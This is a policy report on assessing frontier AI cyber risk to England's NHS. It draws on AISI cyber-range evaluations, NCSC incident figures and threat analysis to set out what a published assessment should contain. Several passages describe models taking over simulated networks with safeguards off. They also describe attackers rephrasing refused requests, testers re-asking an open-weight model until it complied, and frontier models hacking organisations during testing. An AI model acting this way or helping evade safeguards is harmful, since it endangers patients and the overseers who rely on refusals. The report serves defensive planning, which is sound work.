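# Assessing the cyber risk of frontier AI to national health systems: what a published assessment should contain

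## The call for a published assessment

In May 2026 Saif Abed, founding partner of the cyber security advisory firm AbedGraham Group, called for "a transparent and published assessment of the threat posed to the NHS" by AI systems such as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The NHS, or National Health Service, is the United Kingdom's publicly funded health system. Abed also called for a funded strategy to reduce the risks, and argued that both measures would serve patient safety and national security. Digital Health News reported his remarks in *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026).

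NHS England, the body that directs the health service in England, had just told its staff to make its source code private by default from 11 May, citing models that can read and reason about code in bulk. A month earlier, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers to business leaders, had reported that the government's AI Security Institute found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. Abed thought the closure was a sensible temporary step. NHS England also called it temporary, telling Digital Health News that it would last while the organisation assessed the impact of developments in AI. Some kind of assessment was therefore already under way, and Abed called for it to be made public and followed by funding.

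### How the health service divides the work

The NHS in England is made up of many organisations with many computer networks. The Department of Health and Social Care sets policy, and NHS England, which the government is merging into that department, directs the service. Hospitals belong to NHS trusts, each with its own board. General practices, where patients see a family doctor, are mostly small independent businesses under contract. Local authorities and thousands of private and charitable providers deliver adult social care. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own services.

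The UK government's *A cyber resilient health and adult social care system in England* (2023), a strategy that runs to 2030, keeps each of these organisations responsible for its own cyber security. National teams set direction and give central support, and regional partnerships called integrated care systems strengthen resilience across their areas. Within each NHS organisation, the board and its executives are responsible. *Board and executive assurance*, a letter from Tom Wechsler, group director for cyber security at NHS England and the department, sets out what they should examine to satisfy themselves that the right measures are in place.

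National bodies still have considerable information about cyber security across the health service. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill (2026) said that NHS England's security operations centre can monitor more than 1.8 million devices and sends an alert when someone finds a critical flaw. Organisations that handle patient data must also complete a yearly self-assessment, the Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT).

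Central visibility of suppliers is more limited, as the UK government strategy acknowledges. Hospitals and practices buy laboratory services, patient records and booking systems from companies that serve many of them at once, and those companies have suppliers of their own. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's systems and demand payment, hit two such suppliers, the software company Advanced in 2022 and the laboratory company Synnovis in 2024. The Synnovis attack led to 1,500 cancelled operations and appointments and has been linked to a patient's death, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Outlines Coordinated Plan to Boost NHS Cyber Resilience*.

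The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is outside the health service, within the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It shares intelligence about attackers with the NHS, and its vulnerability reporting service has supported trusts and general practices since 2019. The AI Security Institute, which tests the models, is part of another department, the one for science and technology.

No single body has all the knowledge and authority needed for the assessment Abed requested. The NCSC and the institute know most about attackers and models. Trusts and suppliers know which of their machines are out of date, and clinicians know how long a ward can manage without test results. Ministers and the Treasury decide the funding. NHS England is the obvious body to bring this together, but its own staffing is under strain. *NHS job cuts a risk to cybersecurity*, from the health managers' union MiP, quotes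 a board committee's warning that redundancies and reorganisation were drawing scarce specialists away from critical cyber work.

An insurance-based system can be even harder to survey. In Germany, some ninety statutory sickness funds pay for most care, while municipalities, charities and companies own the hospitals. The country has a national network for exchanging health data and a federal cyber agency, but no body that directs hospitals as NHS England directs trusts. Anyone writing an assessment there would have to gather from the owners, or from the sixteen federal states, much of the information that NHS England can request from trusts.

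### Threat, vulnerability, exposure, consequence and risk

Abed asked for an assessment of the *threat* and a strategy to mitigate the *risks*. Security professionals distinguish between these terms, though they are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech, and the difference determines what the document would be useful for.

A hospital laboratory might have a server that receives orders for blood tests and sends the results to the wards. The company that makes its software has found a flaw and released a patch to fix it, but the hospital has not installed the patch because that means stopping the laboratory's machines for a night, and nobody has agreed which night.

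| Term | Meaning | In the laboratory | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A person, group or system that could cause harm, described by its capability, its access and, where it has one, its intent | A criminal group that knows how to use the flaw, holds a stolen password to the hospital's network and wants a ransom | Arrests; limits on who may use the strongest AI models |
| Vulnerability | A weakness in software, equipment or procedure that an attacker can use | The flaw in the server's software | The patch |
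| Exposure | The set of vulnerable systems an attacker can reach, and how long they stay vulnerable | Any office computer in the hospital can reach the server, and the patch is six weeks overdue | Separating the laboratory from the office network; patching sooner |
| Consequence | The harm that follows if an attack succeeds | Wards receive no blood results and surgeons postpone operations | A neighbouring laboratory that can take urgent samples; paper procedures that staff have practised |
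| Risk | The likelihood of a harmful event taken together with its consequences | The chance that the group stops the laboratory this year, together with the harm to patients if it does | Any of these measures |

In this example, a model like Mythos is part of the criminals' capability. It may help them find the flaw or use it sooner, but the flaw was already there and the server was already reachable from the office computers. An AI system can also be a threat without a criminal behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* refers to a series of cases in which frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, hacked organisations during testing. The harm to a hospital would still depend on what the AI system could reach and what stopped working.

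WannaCry is the clearest English case of a cyber incident in which factors other than hostile intent caused most of the harm. In May 2017 this ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in over 100 countries. Nobody had aimed it at the NHS, but by the UK government account it disrupted at least 34% of English trusts because many NHS devices were vulnerable. Most of those devices ran a supported operating system that nobody had patched. The estimated cost was £20 million during the outbreak and £72 million afterwards to restore data and systems. An entirely accurate assessment of hostile intent towards British hospitals, written that April, could have given no warning of this disruption.

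### Why the threat alone cannot guide spending

Suppose two trusts own the same unpatched laboratory server and face the same criminal group. At the first, the server is open to the office network and no other laboratory can take the work. At the second, the server is on a separate network and a neighbour can take urgent samples within hours. For illustration, say the first has a 10% chance in a year of losing its laboratory for 20 days, and the second has a 1% chance of losing it for two days. The expected loss is 2 days a year at the first trust and 0.02 at the second, a hundredfold difference even though the threat is the same. A paper that covered only the threat would give a finance director no reason to fund one trust over the other.

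It would not help in choosing what to buy either. Patching, separating networks and arranging cover from another laboratory each reduce a different part of the risk, and they are often paid for from different budgets. Gill put the government's investment in cyber security across health and social care at £75 million in 2025/26, on top of £375 million since 2017. Whether the £75 million is enough, or went to the right places, depends on how much risk each measure removes.

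A published assessment should give the NHS an order of priority for its security measures, even though it already knows the measures themselves, such as patching servers. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that AI-driven attacks call for the same hygiene measures as older ones, and the evidence since then mostly supports them. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. It found that the weaknesses involved were not new and that the AI tools gave attackers nothing ordinary tools lacked, but that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. A hospital that cannot stop all its machines at once still has to decide which to stop first, and faster attackers make a wrong order more harmful.

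Threat analysis helps to decide which attackers the health service should be able to withstand. The UK government strategy contains a threat model, a short statement of the attacker that planners have in mind. For health care, this is an opportunistic, profit-seeking criminal who will exploit any vulnerable organisation, usually with ransomware. The strategy does not expect every organisation to hold off determined, highly sophisticated attackers of the kind that states employ. That was reasonable in March 2023, when expertise was scarce. Kendall and Jarvis described this scarcity as coming to an end, with models taking over work that used to require rare skill. If they are right, a small trust must now plan for some attackers it could previously leave to others, and the minimum standards drawn from the threat model need to be reviewed. That review would be the first chapter of a risk assessment,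 but Abed's second demand, the funded strategy, needs the remaining chapters as well.

A risk score alone is not enough either. In the strategic risk register for its December 2025 board meeting, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, NHS England (2025) gave widespread, catastrophic cyber attacks a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 5. Multiplied together, these give 25, the highest possible score. The register also gives each risk an "inherent" score, which assumes that controls are absent or have all failed. For cyber attacks, that was also 25. The two scores probably match because a five-point scale is too coarse to show what years of spending on protection achieved, rather than because the spending did not lower the risk. Either way, nobody could use the score to compare two measures.

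A score already at its maximum also cannot rise if the risk grows. At the board meeting of 4 June 2026, Sir Jim Mackey, the chief executive, said that the risk environment had changed "really dramatically". MiP reported that an assessment published that day had raised the cyber risk to the highest possible level, but the score had been at that level since December at the latest. *Risk management* (Marsh and Lester, 2026), a paper for the meeting, described the current score as still "very high" and set a target of 16 by 2030, down from an earlier target of 20.

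### What governments have published

As of early December 2026, neither NHS England nor the Department of Health and Social Care appears to have published an assessment of how frontier AI changes the cyber risk to the health service. Parts of one are spread across documents from different bodies.

A fair amount has been published on the threat, but little of it is about health. The NCSC has published an assessment of AI's effect on the cyber threat to the whole country up to 2027. Its November 2026 report covers health care alongside energy, transport, defence, food and finance, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. When a member of parliament asked about AI and critical infrastructure in June, the answer referred to published evaluations of the latest models (UK Parliament, 2026). Those evaluations concern what a model can do,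 regardless of where it is used. The threat model in the 2023 strategy is specific to health but predates these AI models.

The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, the 2023 version of the national risk register's entry on health and social care, is the closest thing to an official account of consequences. It sets out a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that planners still find plausible. In this scenario, ransomware infects at least half of health and care computer systems and affects all of them, as organisations take systems offline or lose data. Some of the data is never recovered, and the backlog of planned care lasts for months or years. The scenario does not involve AI. The Cabinet Office based it on WannaCry, which lasted four days before a researcher found a way to switch it off.

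A newer edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July as the public version of a classified assessment. The accompanying introduction, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), acknowledges that AI makes cyber attacks in general faster and easier to carry out. It also explains that officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five because malicious risks change more quickly.

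The public record has the least information on exposure. In May, Gill was asked what recent assessment the government had made of NHS data systems' resilience to unauthorised access. Gill listed the DSPT, the monitoring, the spending and a programme of testing and exercises, but referred to no published assessment. NHS England planned an exercise for July 2026 to test whether the service could maintain critical care during a prolonged cyber incident. Marsh and Lester said it would involve a small number of organisations as a sample of the wider system.

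A format for such an assessment already exists. On 11 June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which deals with infectious disease and environmental hazards, published its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). It rates 22 risks to health, from pandemic influenza to extreme heat. For each risk, analysts wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, scored its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and stated how confident they were in each score. The scores have published definitions. A likelihood of 5 means a chance above 25% within five years, and a fatality score of 5 means more than 5,000 deaths. NHS England's December register gives no such ranges beside its scores. None of the 22 risks is a cyber attack, and the assessment does not cover how risks are managed, so even a cyber chapter in the same format would meet only half of Abed's request.

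Any author would also have to state whose risk the scores describe. NHS England rates a cyber incident above a pandemic, while the national register puts a pandemic among the most serious risks to the country. When a board asked about the discrepancy, Marsh and Lester explained that the national register considers the whole country, whereas NHS England's registers cover risks to the organisation itself and take account of the pandemic preparations already in place.

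The position outside the UK is less certain. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, offers guidance on flaws that frontier models uncover, but it is meant for people who defend networks of any kind. A health authority elsewhere may have gone further.

In Britain, the latest move followed a cyber attack in late November on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. He said he had asked the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, to arrange a rapid assessment of cyber defences. IBTimes UK reports that the assessment covers government departments, a category that does not include hospital trusts, general practices or their suppliers.

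## What AI models can do in a cyber attack

Whether skilled attackers are still as scarce as they were in March 2023, when the government published its strategy, depends on what AI models can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this since 2023. In its tests, capability means how well a model performs under stated conditions, which include the task, the access the model starts with, the defences it faces and how much computing it may use.

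A claim about what an AI model can do in a cyber attack should state the conditions under which it holds. Without them, nobody can check a claim such as "AI can hack hospitals" or tell when it has gone out of date. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's test set, and only if the model uses no more than 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on each. AISI adds that, because of this limit, the estimate understates what models can do.

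### From finding a flaw to causing disruption

To stop a hospital's systems, an attacker usually has to find a weakness, get into the network, move from the first machine to the important ones, and then disrupt them. The evidence about what AI models can do is much better for some of these stages than for others.

Models are now very good at finding flaws. AISI tests this with short exercises in which a model must find and use a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the ministers' letter, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, compared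 with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also tested several models on a cloud system shared by many users. Using under £150 in tokens, one model found a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Gaining entry is harder to judge, because AISI's early ranges started with the model already inside the network. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC's annual review found 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, remote services, phishing or misuse of valid accounts. Phishing works by deceiving staff, so a simulated network with no staff cannot show how well a model does it.

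AISI tests how well models can move through a network by using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six, and the average number of steps is a steadier measure.

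Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to a disruptive attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first, getting stuck in the office part of the network, but the later version completed it in three of ten attempts. Hospitals have loosely comparable equipment, such as ventilation plant and laboratory analysers. An attacker may not need to reach that equipment, since WannaCry did its damage through ordinary computers.

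### The Zero Energy test

Both of these ranges were weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through each for the models to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it to test whether a model can discover and exploit a path through a network with no planted route (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The models received one goal, administrative control of the research section, and no advice on how to reach it.

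AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run on the Zero Energy cyber range. This was the first time AISI had used the range. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

| Range | What it simulates | Planted route | Runs in which a model succeeded |
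|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Yes | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network with an industrial control system | Yes | Mythos Preview none, later version 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network of a research company | No | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also faster, with a median time of 15.4 hours against 42.6. Headlines mostly cited the fastest single run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*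 (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it, so the comparison doesn't show how AI compares with a human attacker.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it could do so again. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than one time in twenty. The result is much weaker evidence about any other network, because every run was on the same one.

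How the models succeeded may matter more to a hospital than the price. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Defences that rely on recognising familiar methods would be less useful against an attacker that can do this.

The conditions of the test were unusual in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a public model refuse to help with hacking.
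- The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. In effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
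- The models had no internet access.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That fairly describes the models' skill, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results. But the results are not a floor for the danger to a defended network, because the models faced no security team and had extra access, which both made the test easier.

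Irregular and AISI appear to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat hardened targets, but they tested it on different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning. Irregular concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's testing, the same model took over a network that AISI calls hardened. A health assessment that uses the word should list the controls the word refers to.

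OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its top category for cyber risk, if the model meets either of two tests without human help. The first is to find and develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gives both Astra models this rating, and AISI considers that its own results support it. Zero Energy is relevant to the second test, but it cannot show whether a model meets the first because it is not a real-world critical system.

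### How fast capability is growing

AISI also tracks how long a cyber task the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

The national risk register assesses malicious risks over two years. In that time, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months, or about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a law. A 34-fold increase in task length would not mean 34 times the harm, since an attacker who can already take over a network gains less from being able to complete longer tasks.

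Other researchers have found similar rates using different tasks. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests models on software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

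The 4.7-month figure probably now understates the pace of progress. When AISI published it in May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already gone well beyond the trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its test set had also become too easy to show which. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. In December AISI described progress since April as striking and saw no evidence that it would slow down. An NHS assessment could give 4.7 months as the last measured rate, with its date, and plan for faster progress.

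### From a simulated company to a real hospital

In Zero Energy, a model took over a hardened company network for $168. That result would carry over to an NHS hospital only if the range resembles the hospital's network, defenders would not intervene, attackers can get such a model, and its safeguards would not stop them.

#### The network

Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or old equipment, all of which hospitals have. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network has fewer ways in but also less to navigate once inside. A large hospital might therefore be easier to enter than Zero Energy, but the route from an office computer to the laboratory server could be longer and more confusing.

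On the day AISI published its results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own, but cautioned that the test did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Whether a particular trust is vulnerable depends on its exposure, which a test on a fictional company cannot measure.

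#### The defenders

Zero Energy does not show how an attack by a model would go if defenders were monitoring the network. Haigh said that the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's scores give some further reason to doubt that one could. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate in Irregular's exercises on evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%, while the scores for finding flaws and attacking networks both rose to 100%.

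A hospital cannot assume that its own defenders would react in time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two exercises, reported by the US cyber security agency CISA in August 2026, in which the agency's staff played the attacker. They got into both organisations. A water facility quickly isolated them, but a government body received security alerts and failed to act on them. The NHS could fail at the same point, because an alert from NHS England's operations centre helps only if somebody at the trust acts on it.

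A median run of 15.4 hours that began at six in the evening would end at about half past nine the next morning. The fastest run would end before midnight. A trust whose security staff work office hours would miss most of the median run and all of the fastest one. The models were tested on a range that nobody was monitoring. An intruder trying to stay hidden would probably have to go more slowly, which would give defenders more time.

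#### Access to the model

OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards on and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users. Attackers may soon be able to avoid these restrictions by using similarly capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

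The shorter and longer estimates of the lag come from different tests. On short exercises, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer ranges than short exercises and treats them as weaker evidence of the lag. But taking over a hospital network is much more like a range than a short exercise, so a health assessment should give more weight to the longer estimate.

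Haigh used a lag of four to six months and expected open models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from Astra's release in mid-November, gives a date between mid-March and mid-June 2027. That is a short time for a trust to replace equipment, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI said its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump of April 2026. On the same lag, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview should have appeared between early August and early November 2026. An assessor could ask AISI whether one did and adjust the 2027 date accordingly.

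Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back, because a criminal group that can afford one attempt can afford hundreds. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones, however, so the cheapest run was also less useful.

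#### The safeguards

AISI switched off the safeguards used on public models, so its tests provide little evidence about them. OpenAI's own figures suggest that these safeguards have improved. In its tests with requests designed to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that got through still matters, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. On the other hand, a 15-hour intrusion requires the model to comply with a long series of requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts that it considers high-risk. The refusal rate on single requests therefore does not show how often the safeguards would stop an entire attack.

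These protections are unreliable once a model's weights are public. People can often undo the training that makes an open model refuse requests, and the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

If an open-weight model reaches Astra's level in 2027, attackers will have both access to the capability and a way round the safeguards. An assessor who multiplied the probabilities of these two conditions as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

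As of December 2026, the evidence indicates that a model with its safeguards off could probably take over some poorly maintained hospital networks if it already had a foothold and nobody responded. Criminals cannot easily get that model today, but they may have an equivalent within months. It is unknown whether the model could beat an alert security team. Of these conditions, having such a team is the one a health service can influence most.

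Haigh advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be on it, fix flaws within hours rather than days, monitor continuously, and remove old equipment that nobody can patch or monitor. He acknowledged that none of this was new. He also advised them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. For the NHS in England, that includes the March 2023 threat model, the 2023 worst-case scenario and the December 2025 risk register.

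### What a test on a simulated hospital would add

Assessors can test two of these conditions directly, the network and the defenders. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI also plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from one starting point outside the network and one inside. A hospital version could use the same design and add patient records, a laboratory system, imaging, some machines that nobody can update, and a link to an outside supplier. A real trust's security staff could defend it with their usual tools and rota.

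The measure of success would also have to change. Wards can keep working for some time after an attacker gains administrative control of the network, so for a hospital it would be more useful to record when the wards stop receiving blood results. The record should include the effects of the defenders' actions, because disconnecting the laboratory to contain the intruder also leaves the wards without results, a loss that would not need to be counted in a company range.

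Recorded times would also stay informative for longer than a pass or fail result. Zero Energy took five months to build and models solved it at the first attempt, so its pass rate no longer distinguishes between the best models. If a hospital range recorded hours to detection, hours to isolation and hours of lost service, assessors could still use it to tell whether a new model was more dangerous than the last, or whether a night shift in the security team was worth its cost.

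The choice of model would depend on the question. A public model with its safeguards on would show what an ordinary user could do now, and the best open-weight model would show what a criminal group could run in private. A frontier model with its safeguards off would give some warning of what attackers might be able to do the following year. Human attackers could also try the range with and without AI help. The difference between their results is the uplift, which AISI did not measure on Zero Energy. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,000, so most of the money would go on building the simulated hospital and staffing its defence.

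## Who or what might attack a health service

Tests on simulated networks measure a model's skill. Whether anyone uses that skill against a hospital depends on who has the model, what they want and which systems they can reach. Security analysts usually divide a threat into intent, capability and opportunity (roughly, access). A group that wants to extort money from a hospital, and knows how, poses little danger if it cannot reach the hospital's systems.

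An attacker's intent is hard to observe and can change within days, for example when a diplomatic dispute becomes a conflict. Capability used to change slowly because groups had to recruit and train skilled people, so planners could treat a criminal group's skill as roughly fixed for several years. AI makes that assumption unsafe for both criminals and states, though it affects the two differently.

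### Ransomware groups

Ransomware groups want money. A hospital is a promising victim because every hour without its systems puts pressure on managers to pay, and because it holds records that patients would not want published. Companies that hold health data are attractive because of their records too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists two Australian examples. A 2022 breach at Medibank, the country's largest health insurer, compromised the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. A 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, exposed information about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration.

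These groups look for any organisation with a weakness they can use, so they seldom need an opportunity specific to health care. They now use AI for some of this search. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers are rapidly adopting autonomous offensive frameworks, programs in which an AI model operates ordinary hacking tools and uses the results to select the next step. The frameworks began as aids for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to probe their defences. Criminals often combine them with open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked such frameworks on 8,105 host computers, some of which probably belong to legitimate testers.

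According to the NCSC, these attacks mostly succeed through simple weaknesses such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, so AI has probably done more so far to increase the number of targets than to improve the attacks. An attempt is worthwhile if the ransom, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost. If one attempt in fifty ends in a payment and each takes £10,000 of skilled labour, only victims who would pay more than £500,000 are worth attacking. If software cuts the cost to £150, that threshold falls to £7,500, which a general practice or a care home might be able to pay.

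Costs would fall by less than this, since the group still has to negotiate with victims and launder the money. Even so, the English health service includes thousands of small organisations that may have been safe mainly because they were not worth a skilled criminal's time. A threat assessment that ranks likely victims by size or income would miss the increased risk to them.

AI can also make attacks faster and more persistent. An automated attacker can work through the night and retry after a failure without extra human labour. For a trust with a small security team, the number of simultaneous attempts may matter as much as the speed of each one, because staff have to work out which alerts are serious.

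The evidence on skill is more mixed. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning the ability to direct models and tools through a series of steps, now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. The NCSC found that the tools in recent attacks gave criminals no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. Both findings can be true if AI mainly lets less skilled people do what skilled people already did. However, Anthropic's sample includes only people it caught using its own models, so it would miss a group running an open model on its own computers.

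### States

State attackers usually want intelligence, or access they could use later. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that "adversaries are prepositioning today". Prepositioning means establishing a foothold in an important system before deciding whether to disrupt it. An intruder doing this could stay in a hospital's systems for a long time without affecting its patients.

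In the same lecture, Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency believed about 75% of them were linked to states. Horne named Russia, China and Iran among the hostile states targeting essential services.

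The three-quarters figure covers all infrastructure and only the incidents that the NCSC managed, so it doesn't show that states carry out three-quarters of attacks on hospitals. A foreign intelligence operation is probably more likely to reach the NCSC than a ransomware attempt on a care home. The figure also measures incidents rather than harm, so a hidden foothold counts the same as an attack like the one on Synnovis, which forced hospitals to postpone operations and appointments. Even if the health service faces more state intrusions than its 2023 threat model assumed, criminals could still cause most of the disruption to clinical services.

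Some attackers belong in both categories. The British government attributed the WannaCry ransomware to North Korean state hackers. An assessment should therefore describe what an attacker is likely to do to a hospital as well as who employs them, since the wards would lose the same systems whoever the attacker worked for.

States are limited more by skilled staff than by money. A team of specialists can manage only a limited number of intrusions at once, so it will choose the most valuable ones. If AI takes over the routine work, the same team can maintain footholds in more organisations, including a regional laboratory or a software supplier that was previously not worth the effort. Speed is less useful to a spy who wants to avoid notice, but it would matter if a government decided to disrupt many organisations at once.

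States can benefit from AI without their own frontier laboratory. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian cyber actors have adapted and retrained open-source models for their intelligence needs instead of building their own. China has made significant progress in AI despite having less advanced chips. Developers' monitoring of accounts gives no protection against retrained open models.

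### The NCSC's incident figures

The NCSC's annual figures seem to show that the year to August 2026 was less dangerous than the year before, at least in terms of the most serious incidents. ITPro gives the figures for the later year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives those for the earlier one.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
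| Incidents needing NCSC support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with Horne's speech at CYBERUK 2026. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) quotes him as saying that nationally significant incidents had held fairly steady at four a week since the previous October, and that hostile governments were now behind most of them. Four a week is about 208 a year, not 80. The NCSC may have changed its criteria. Until it explains the difference, a health assessment should not use these figures to show that the threat is rising or falling.

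They also stop too early to cover the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has described, which began in September 2026, the month after the reporting year ended. The NCSC had already expected AI tools to increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. According to IBTimes UK, some of the recent incidents caused downtime, while others left compromised systems that an attacker could use to go further.

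On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that public sector organisations were particularly affected. This is a steep increase, since those six months include September and October, when attacks were already rising. But Burnham didn't say how many reports there were, and a rise from 10 to 20 would call for a different response from a rise from 500 to 1,000. Some of the increase may also be due to organisations becoming better at recognising AI-assisted attacks or more willing to report them.

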